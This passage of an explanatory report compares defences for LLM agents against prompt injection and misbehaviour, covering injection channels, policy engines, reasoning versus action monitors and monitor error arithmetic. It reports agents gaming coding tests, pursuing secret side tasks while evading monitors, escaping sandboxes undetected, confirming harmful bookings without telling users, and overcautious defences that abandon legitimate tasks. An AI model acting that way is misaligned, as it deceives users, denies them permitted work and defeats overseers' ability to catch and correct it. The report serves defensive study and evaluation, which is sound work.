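Labels can also preserve information from earlier steps. If the budget inherits the payroll's label when the assistant copies the salaries into it, a check on permitted readers can stop the email to Bob without reviewing those steps. But the label has to stay with the file overnight. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* warns of a private budget that an agent retrieves for one user and later reveals to another through its stored memory. Cai and colleagues report that NeuroTaint, the tool that looks for influence in finished logs, found 28 of 30 flows that crossed between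 sessions or agents, while a simpler detector found five. NeuroTaint could help Ana's company work out how the salaries reached Bob, but only after he had received them.

#### When nobody has planted anything

The facts that make an action harmful may also be spread over several pages. For example, the company directory might show that Bob has moved to a supplier's bid team, while the budget's cover page bars bidders from reading it. Neither page is suspicious, but together they mean Bob shouldn't get the budget.

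Zhou, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *SEAM*, built 600 tasks of this kind for agents that operate a screen. In one, a user asks for a spa session for a client. According to the client's record, she should avoid water above 38°C because she is pregnant, but the session's page lists the hot tub at 40°C. Claude Opus 5.5 never took the harmful action, but it left more than a fifth of the harmless versions of the tasks unfinished. General-purpose agents running open-weight models and several other commercial models took the harmful action in 17.5% to 91.6% of runs. When the user's instruction stated the danger in one sentence, that range fell to between 1.1% and 22.0%.

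In 81% to 87% of the harmful runs by one DeepSeek model that reasoned before acting, the written reasoning described the conflict. The agent then confirmed the booking anyway, usually without telling the user. A monitor reading the reasoning could have caught these runs. When an earlier version ran without extended reasoning, its text almost never included the relevant fact before the harm, so a monitor reading that text would rarely have found a warning.

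Zhou and colleagues also tried asking the agent, just before the final click, whether it should go ahead. This reduced harmful bookings by only 5 to 12 percentage points. Agents rarely considered a fact they had read in an email several screens earlier.

Models did much better when the researchers gave them the relevant pages together and asked afresh whether to proceed. Those that reasoned first answered "stop" for 90% to 97% of the harmful tasks and 9% to 15% of the harmless ones. This is the best evidence here for using a separate reviewer, although someone had already picked out the right pages. Auto mode's classifier couldn't make this judgment because it receives no tool results. A reviewer that reads the directory and the cover page could work out that Bob shouldn't have the budget, but it would also read anything an attacker had written there.

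## Which layer catches more when they are tested side by side?

Nobody seems to have tested every defence described so far against the same attacks. Existing comparisons fall into two groups. In the first, researchers plant instructions in what an agent reads and count how often the attacker succeeds. In the second, the agent misbehaves without an attacker, usually because researchers have given it a secret harmful task, and they count how often a monitor detects the misbehaviour.

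The two kinds of test give a monitor different evidence. In a secret-task test, researchers delete the harmful instruction from the record before the monitor reads it, so the monitor can detect the task only from the agent's conduct and reasoning. In a hijack, the instruction stays in the tool result, where a monitor might find it or be misled by it. An agent with a secret task is also often told to avoid detection, whereas Ana's assistant thinks it is helping her.

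### Injected goals on a live machine

Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban (2026), in *LivePI*, ran an agent called OpenClaw on a real virtual machine, with working test accounts for email and chat and a cryptocurrency wallet holding a small balance. They attacked it in 169 ways. The attacker's goals included forwarding a summary of the inbox, switching off the firewall and transferring money from the wallet. Without the researchers' added defences, attacks succeeded at these rates:

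| Where the attack arrives | Attacks | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.3-Codex | Range across five models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group chat | 15 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Email | 50 | 2% | 20% | 2% to 20% |
| Local document | 50 | 0% | 34% | 0% to 50% |
| Link to a code repository | 4 | 50% | 100% | 50% to 100% |
| Online tutorial | 50 | 0% | 0% | 0% to 20% |
| All | 169 | 10.7% | 27.2% | 10.7% to 29.6% |

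Every group-chat attack worked on every model, partly because OpenClaw's software passed a message from any member of the group to the model as though the agent's user had written it. Emails and files, by contrast, arrived marked as tool results. Group chat accounted for 15 of the 18 successful attacks on Claude Opus 4.6, so labelling those messages correctly might have protected that agent more than a better model would have.

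Zhao and colleagues then added two layers of defence. A filter searches incoming text for known attack patterns. A policy engine allows each tool call, blocks it or sends it to a person, using fixed rules about the tool, its arguments, the filter's findings and the session so far. With GPT-5.3-Codex, the attack success rate fell from 27.2% to zero. On 123 ordinary tasks, the defence interrupted 9 of 899 tool calls, sending 8 for review and blocking 1.

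The researchers report results only for both layers together, so it's unclear how much each contributed. The policy engine probably stopped the repository attacks, since those contained no planted instruction for the filter to find. They hid harmful code in a software package, and the code ran when the agent imported the package.

The zero overstates the protection in two ways. Seven of the rules were written for the resources these attacks targeted, such as the wallet, and Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the result does not show general protection. They also count an attack as stopped if its tool call is sent to a person for review. The attack is only stopped if that person refuses the call, and most of the testers in Anthropic's study did not refuse.

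### Eight defences on tasks like Ana's

Wang and colleagues tested eight defences separately on a GPT-4o mini agent, using a benchmark they built for context-dependent tasks. Four of the defences work on text: marking untrusted content with delimiters, paraphrasing it, adding a warning to the prompt, and repeating the user's request after each tool result. The other four work on actions: Progent, Task Shield, a filter that removes tools the task shouldn't need, and MELON, which reruns the agent with the user's request masked and blocks any call that still appears.

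The benchmark has five kinds of attack:

- The planted text makes the agent call a different tool.
- It changes an argument, such as an account number or a file name.
- It invents a fact that sends the agent down the wrong branch of an if-then request.
- It corrupts a calculation, for instance by reversing "lowest" and "highest".
- It abuses permission that the user gave the agent to follow instructions in a file.

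Progent and MELON reduced the success rate of the first and last kinds of attack to nearly zero. The other three kinds still succeeded often, whichever defence the agent used. Ana's leak is the second kind, because only the recipient is wrong.

The text defences hardly reduced attacks at all, but they cost little. The next table gives each defence's cost relative to an undefended agent.

| Defence | Time | Input tokens |
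|---|---|---|
| The four text defences | 94% to 105% | 97% to 107% |
| Tool filter | 84% | 77% |
| Progent | 79% | 104% |
| MELON | 192% | 213% |
| Task Shield | 311% | 178% |

Progent's speed is misleading because it often refused early and ended the task. The agent completed fewer than 30% of its legitimate tasks in this context-dependent setting, although Progent had only a small effect on utility in AgentDojo.

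This comparison favours checks on actions, but less decisively than it seems to. The text defences were all simple prompt changes, and none was a trained classifier. The action defences did not include CaMeL or FIDES, which check where an argument came from and were designed for attacks like the one on Ana.

### The model and the monitor in the Trajectory Labs test

Anthropic paid Trajectory Labs, an outside testing company, to compare auto mode with OpenAI's Auto-review. The testers used 72 injection scenarios that Anthropic had not seen and ran each 10 times, for 720 attempts per model. A successful attack would have done something irreversible, such as leaking sensitive data or committing fraud.

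| Agent | Second model reviewing actions | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 | Auto mode | 0% |
| Anthropic's latest models | None | 0.09% on average |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Auto-review | 5.83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | 19.03% |

Auto mode's score is perfect, but the second row shows that only about one attempt in 1,100 succeeded without it, so there was almost nothing left for it to block. The test is therefore good evidence that the Claude models resisted these attacks, but it provides almost no evidence about the classifier that reviews their actions.

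Auto-review had more to catch. Attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 69% less often with it than without it, which is clearer evidence that the monitor helps, even though its final score is worse. Some of that reduction may be due to the sandbox, which Codex uses with Auto-review but not in its full-access mode.

Trajectory Labs had tuned the attacks against Claude Opus 4.7, an older model that was not in the comparison. It is unclear which models this favours. The attacks might work better on newer Claude models than on GPT-5.6 Sol, which would make the Claude results more impressive. But Anthropic may also have fixed the weaknesses those attacks exploit when it trained the newer models. Nobody adjusted the attacks to the tested models or the monitors, but an attacker with a particular target would.

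The true success rate could be above zero even though none of the 720 attempts succeeded. If the attempts were all independent, a true rate of up to about 0.4% would be compatible with this result at the 95% confidence level. But the ten runs of each scenario tend to turn out alike. If they always did, there would be only 72 independent attempts, and the true rate could be as high as 4%.

The testers used their own browser connection, so the test left out any safeguards in the two companies' browser extensions. They tested the versions available on July 17, and OpenAI updated Auto-review soon afterwards.

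### When the agent itself misbehaves

Reading the agent's reasoning is more useful when there is no attacker. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) studied a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks. Instead of writing code that passed a set of tests, it sometimes arranged for the tests not to run. A GPT-4o monitor caught about 95% of the cheating when it saw the model's actions and reasoning, and about 60% when it saw only the actions.

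*Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan et al., December 2025) extended the comparison with 13 evaluations covering 24 environments. Monitors that read the reasoning did substantially better than those given only actions and final answers, and longer reasoning was generally easier to monitor. The gain of more than 50 percentage points for GPT-5 in METR's *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026) is consistent with these results.

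These agents often wrote down what they were doing wrong. An assistant that has been deceived would not do this, so reasoning monitors may not have the same advantage against hijacking.

In *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents*, Storf, Barton-Cooper and colleagues (2026) withheld the agent's reasoning from their monitor because reasoning can be inaccurate or hard to read, and because future models may not write any. The monitor receives the user's messages, the tool calls and the tool results, and scores the whole run from 1 to 10 for suspicion.

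The researchers tested the monitors on 7,500 runs in five settings. Half were ordinary runs, and in the other half the agent had a secret side task. In one setting, for example, an agent arranging a meeting by email also had to forward sensitive messages outside. The researchers tuned the monitors on 2,000 invented runs, and the improvements carried over to agents working in real sandboxes. But choosing the best of several prompts worked as well as elaborate automatic tuning, and further tuning mostly fitted the monitors to the invented runs.

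One of the five settings was AgentDojo, but Storf and colleagues gave the agent its harmful task directly instead of planting it in a tool result, then removed that message from the record. A high score would therefore show that the monitor can detect a leak, but not that it can handle an attacker's text in a tool result. They also excluded runs in which the agent tried the side task and failed, which made up about 49% of the runs with a side task. This gave them reliable examples of completed harm, but a deployed monitor would also have to deal with failed attempts.

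### Why more information can make a monitor worse

A monitor that sees both an agent's reasoning and its actions often isn't the best one, even when the reasoning contains useful evidence. One group of researchers compared four monitors on agents with secret side tasks in office work, programming and machine-learning engineering. One monitor saw only the actions, one saw only the reasoning, and one saw both. The fourth used two models. The first read everything and picked out the suspicious passages, and the second gave a score after seeing only those passages and a description of the agent's main task.

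The two-stage monitor was best in seven of the eight combinations of monitor model and environment tested, and the monitor that received everything at once was best in the eighth. The action-only monitor was never best, and it was worst in five. In the programming tests with GPT-4.1 mini as the monitor model, the two-stage version caught 16.8 percentage points more sabotage than the next-best method, at a false-alarm rate of 1%.

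The reason seems to be that agents' explanations are too convincing. An agent may openly quote its secret task in its reasoning as if it were part of the job. A monitor that reads a lot of this reasoning can wrongly conclude that the user asked for the task, even though it also has the user's actual request, which doesn't include it. In the two-stage version, the second model reads much less of the agent's account, so it more easily detects that the passages don't match the request.

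The length of the record also affects how much a monitor catches. A monitor that read only what Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote outside its tool calls caught 61.7% of subtle side tasks when the model worked without extended reasoning and 20.0% when it worked with it. The records without extended reasoning were about a tenth as long.

Something similar may explain why Anthropic's classifier did worse when it also received the agent's messages and the tool results. *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* (Brodsky, 2026) reports on research suggesting that monitoring can fail when the reasoning is the main clue that something is wrong.

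The two-stage method has limits. In the office tasks, the first model sometimes accepted the agent's excuse and did not pass on the incriminating passage. The records were also fairly short, from about 1,000 to 40,000 tokens. Filtering helped the weaker monitor models more than the stronger one.

Monitors that read the agent's reasoning caught much more when the agent believed its notes were private, while action-only monitors did about equally well either way. OpenAI has since found that agents write noticeably less reasoning when they know they are being monitored, according to 凤凰网科技.

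### Newer models and action-only monitors

That stability may not last. In December 2026, Taylor and colleagues at UK AISI published a test in which models tried to leave simulated sandboxes while a monitor checked their actions without seeing their reasoning. In the most weakly protected sandbox, 45% of the attempts Claude Mythos 5.2 made succeeded without an alert, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. 凤凰网科技 also reports 32% for the newest model tested, whose developer the institute did not name.

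The institute measured the 45% on a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off, and excluded the runs in which the model refused to try, which made up 64% of all Mythos 5.2's runs. If refusals were equally common in the weakest sandbox, the model escaped unnoticed in about 16% of the runs there (45% of the remaining 36%). The monitor caught nearly all the cases that needed the most complex actions, so it mainly missed escapes that took fewer or simpler steps.

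The comparison with earlier models shows that the same monitor's miss rate can rise because the agent has become better at avoiding it. It doesn't show that a reasoning monitor would have done better. GPT-6 Astra's results suggest that newer models can also keep more out of their reasoning, although when OpenAI's agents tried to tamper with their own records, the attempts were still clear from their reasoning.

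None of the models had been hijacked. A hijacked agent might escape as skillfully if the attacker's text contained instructions to do so, but most attacks in this report use tools the agent already has permission to use.

### One dangerous call in 10,000

Harmful actions are usually far more common in tests than in real work. Half of Storf and colleagues' runs contained one, for example. False alarms would therefore make up a much larger share of alarms in practice.

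Suppose one tool call in 10,000 is dangerous, and the monitor has the error rates that Anthropic measured for auto mode in March, a 17% miss rate and a 0.4% false-alarm rate. The real share of dangerous calls is unknown, so the 1 in 10,000 is only for illustration. In a million calls, the monitor would do this:

| | Blocked | Allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 dangerous calls | 83 | 17 |
| 999,900 harmless calls | About 4,000 | About 995,900 |

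Of roughly 4,083 blocked calls, 83 were dangerous, so only about 2% of the blocks were correct. In general, if r is the share of calls that are dangerous, m the miss rate and f the false-alarm rate,

share of blocks that are correct = r(1 − m) / [ r(1 − m) + (1 − r)f ]

A monitor that missed nothing would raise this share only from 2.0% to 2.4%. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 0.4% to 0.04% would raise it to about 17%. Storf and colleagues therefore tuned their monitors mainly for low false-alarm rates.

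Whether 2% is acceptable depends on what happens after a block. If a person spent five minutes on each block, finding the 83 dangerous calls would take about 340 hours. Auto mode usually has the agent try another approach, which takes much less effort, so it can tolerate many more false alarms than a system that sends every block to a person.

Anthropic says that about 10% of auto mode sessions at Gusto, one of its customers, included a blocked call, and cites this as evidence that the classifier is useful. False alarms alone could produce that figure, because with a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, a session with 26 harmless calls would have about a 10% chance of at least one false alarm.

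### What two layers miss together

Adding a layer can reduce misses a great deal. Suppose a filter on Ana's notes misses 10% of attacks and a judge of tool calls misses 5.7%, auto mode's rate for synthetic data leaks. If either can stop an attack, the attack succeeds only when both miss it:

P(both miss) = P(filter misses) × P(judge misses, given that the filter missed)

If the failures are independent, the judge still misses 5.7% of the attacks that get past the filter, so the layers together miss 0.10 × 0.057, or 0.57%, about one attack in 175. But if the judge misses half of the attacks that get past the filter, the combined miss rate is 5%, hardly better than the judge alone. Given only the two layers' separate miss rates, the combined rate could be anywhere from zero to 5.7%, depending on how much the failures overlap.

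In Anthropic's study of paid testers, the dangerous commands that auto mode missed were also harder for people to recognise. The testers approved 910 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and auto mode allowed 116. If their mistakes had been independent, about 100 commands would have got past both, but 110 did. The difference is small because the testers approved most of the commands, but they refused 14.6% of those that auto mode blocked and only 5.2% of those it allowed.

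Ana's layers could fail together, since a false claim about Bob's address might get past both the filter and a judge that reads the notes. A check on labels depends on where the address came from, not on whether the claim is plausible, so it fails for different reasons. Layers that use different evidence are more likely to catch what the others miss than several models reading the same text.

If either layer can block a call, their false-alarm rates roughly add up, so layers with rates of 1% and 0.4% will together block about 1.4% of harmless calls.

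If a call is stopped only when both layers object, combining them catches fewer attacks than using either alone. With independent failures, the filter and the judge would together miss about 15% of attacks, but they would raise far fewer false alarms. Auto mode has this tradeoff because its second stage can release calls that the first stage blocked.

Systems that review records afterwards can have the same problem. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, points out that Anthropic publishes how often its monitors flag synthetic attacks, but not how many of those cases reach a human reviewer. Later filters may discard some flagged cases, so the whole process could have a much higher miss rate than the monitor alone.

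### What a fixed set of attacks measures

All of these calculations take the miss rate as given, but it depends heavily on how the attacks were generated. AISI's *Attack policy selection can make monitor evaluations misleading* (2026) reports that one monitor missed between 0.2% and 23% of successful attacks, depending on the method the researchers used.

*UK Institute Finds AI Safety Monitors Missed Up to 23% of Attacks* (Faisal, 2026) describes a test of a retired OpenAI monitor, built on GPT-5.4, that read both the agent's actions and its reasoning. The agent, an open-weight model called Qwen 3.8 27B, worked on 30 tasks that involved setting up cloud computing systems. It also had a secret harmful task, such as switching off two-factor authentication, and orders to avoid detection. The monitor missed at most 0.5% of attacks prepared with standard prompts. The higher miss rates appeared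 only when the researchers optimised the attacks.

This was another secret-task test, but the reason for the gap applies to injection as well. If s(a) is the chance that attack a succeeds, a test with n fixed attacks reports the average:

[ s(a₁) + … + s(aₙ) ] / n

An attacker who can keep trying cares about the success rate of the best wording, not the average across all wordings. If 99 wordings never work and one always does, the benchmark's success rate is 1%, but an attacker who finds the one that works will succeed every time.

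Published tests of prompt injection mostly report averages. All five existing benchmarks that Wang et al. examined use attacks written from templates, while 14 of the 37 attack papers they reviewed used automated search. He et al.'s automated attacker, which adapted to each defence, showed how much difference automation can make.

Fixed tests overstate the performance of some layers more than others. Text filters benefit most from fixed wordings, because rewording an attack may get it past a filter but can't change the result of a rule that compares the recipient's address with a list. Policies benefit in much the same way from fixed goals, because the developer can write a rule for each one. LivePI has five goals, and its seven extra rules protect the things those goals threaten, so an attacker facing those rules would look for a goal outside the five.

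A fairer comparison would let the attacker change both the wording and the goal, and would give every defence the same tasks and number of attempts. It would also report how much legitimate work the agent still finished.

### A guarantee and a recall figure

Even a perfect set of attacks wouldn't make every layer's results directly comparable. CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks in a run of AgentDojo, and auto mode stopped all 720 attempts against each model in the Trajectory Labs test. Both attack success rates are zero, but the reasons to expect the next attack to fail are different.

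CaMeL's guarantee comes from its design. If the policy and the interpreter are correct, no text in the notes, including text nobody has written yet, can make an email go out to an address that the policy forbids. Tests can reveal bugs that break this guarantee, as those by Garby and colleagues did, but passing tests doesn't prove it. Auto mode has no such guarantee. Its recall is estimated from a sample and holds only for attacks that resemble the sample.

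On the other hand, a guarantee covers only what the rule mentions. Suppose Ana's company uses code to block all email to outsiders. The rule stops every leak to a stranger and does nothing when the assistant sends Bob the wrong file. Suppose also that a judge misses 10% of both kinds of attack. Their scores on a test of 100 attacks would depend on the mix:

| Attacks in the test | Missed by the rule | Missed by the judge |
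|---|---|---|
| 95 leaks to strangers, 5 wrong files to Bob | 5 | 10 |
| 50 of each | 50 | 10 |
| 5 leaks to strangers, 95 wrong files to Bob | 95 | 10 |

The rule catches more than the judge in the first test and less in the other two, although neither defence has changed. The benchmark's designer chooses the mix of attacks, but in practice the attacker chooses it. An attacker who knew about the rule would send only wrong files to Bob, and the rule would miss every one of them, even though its guarantee about strangers would still hold. The judge's 10% might not hold either, because the attacker could keep rewording the planted line until the judge accepted it.
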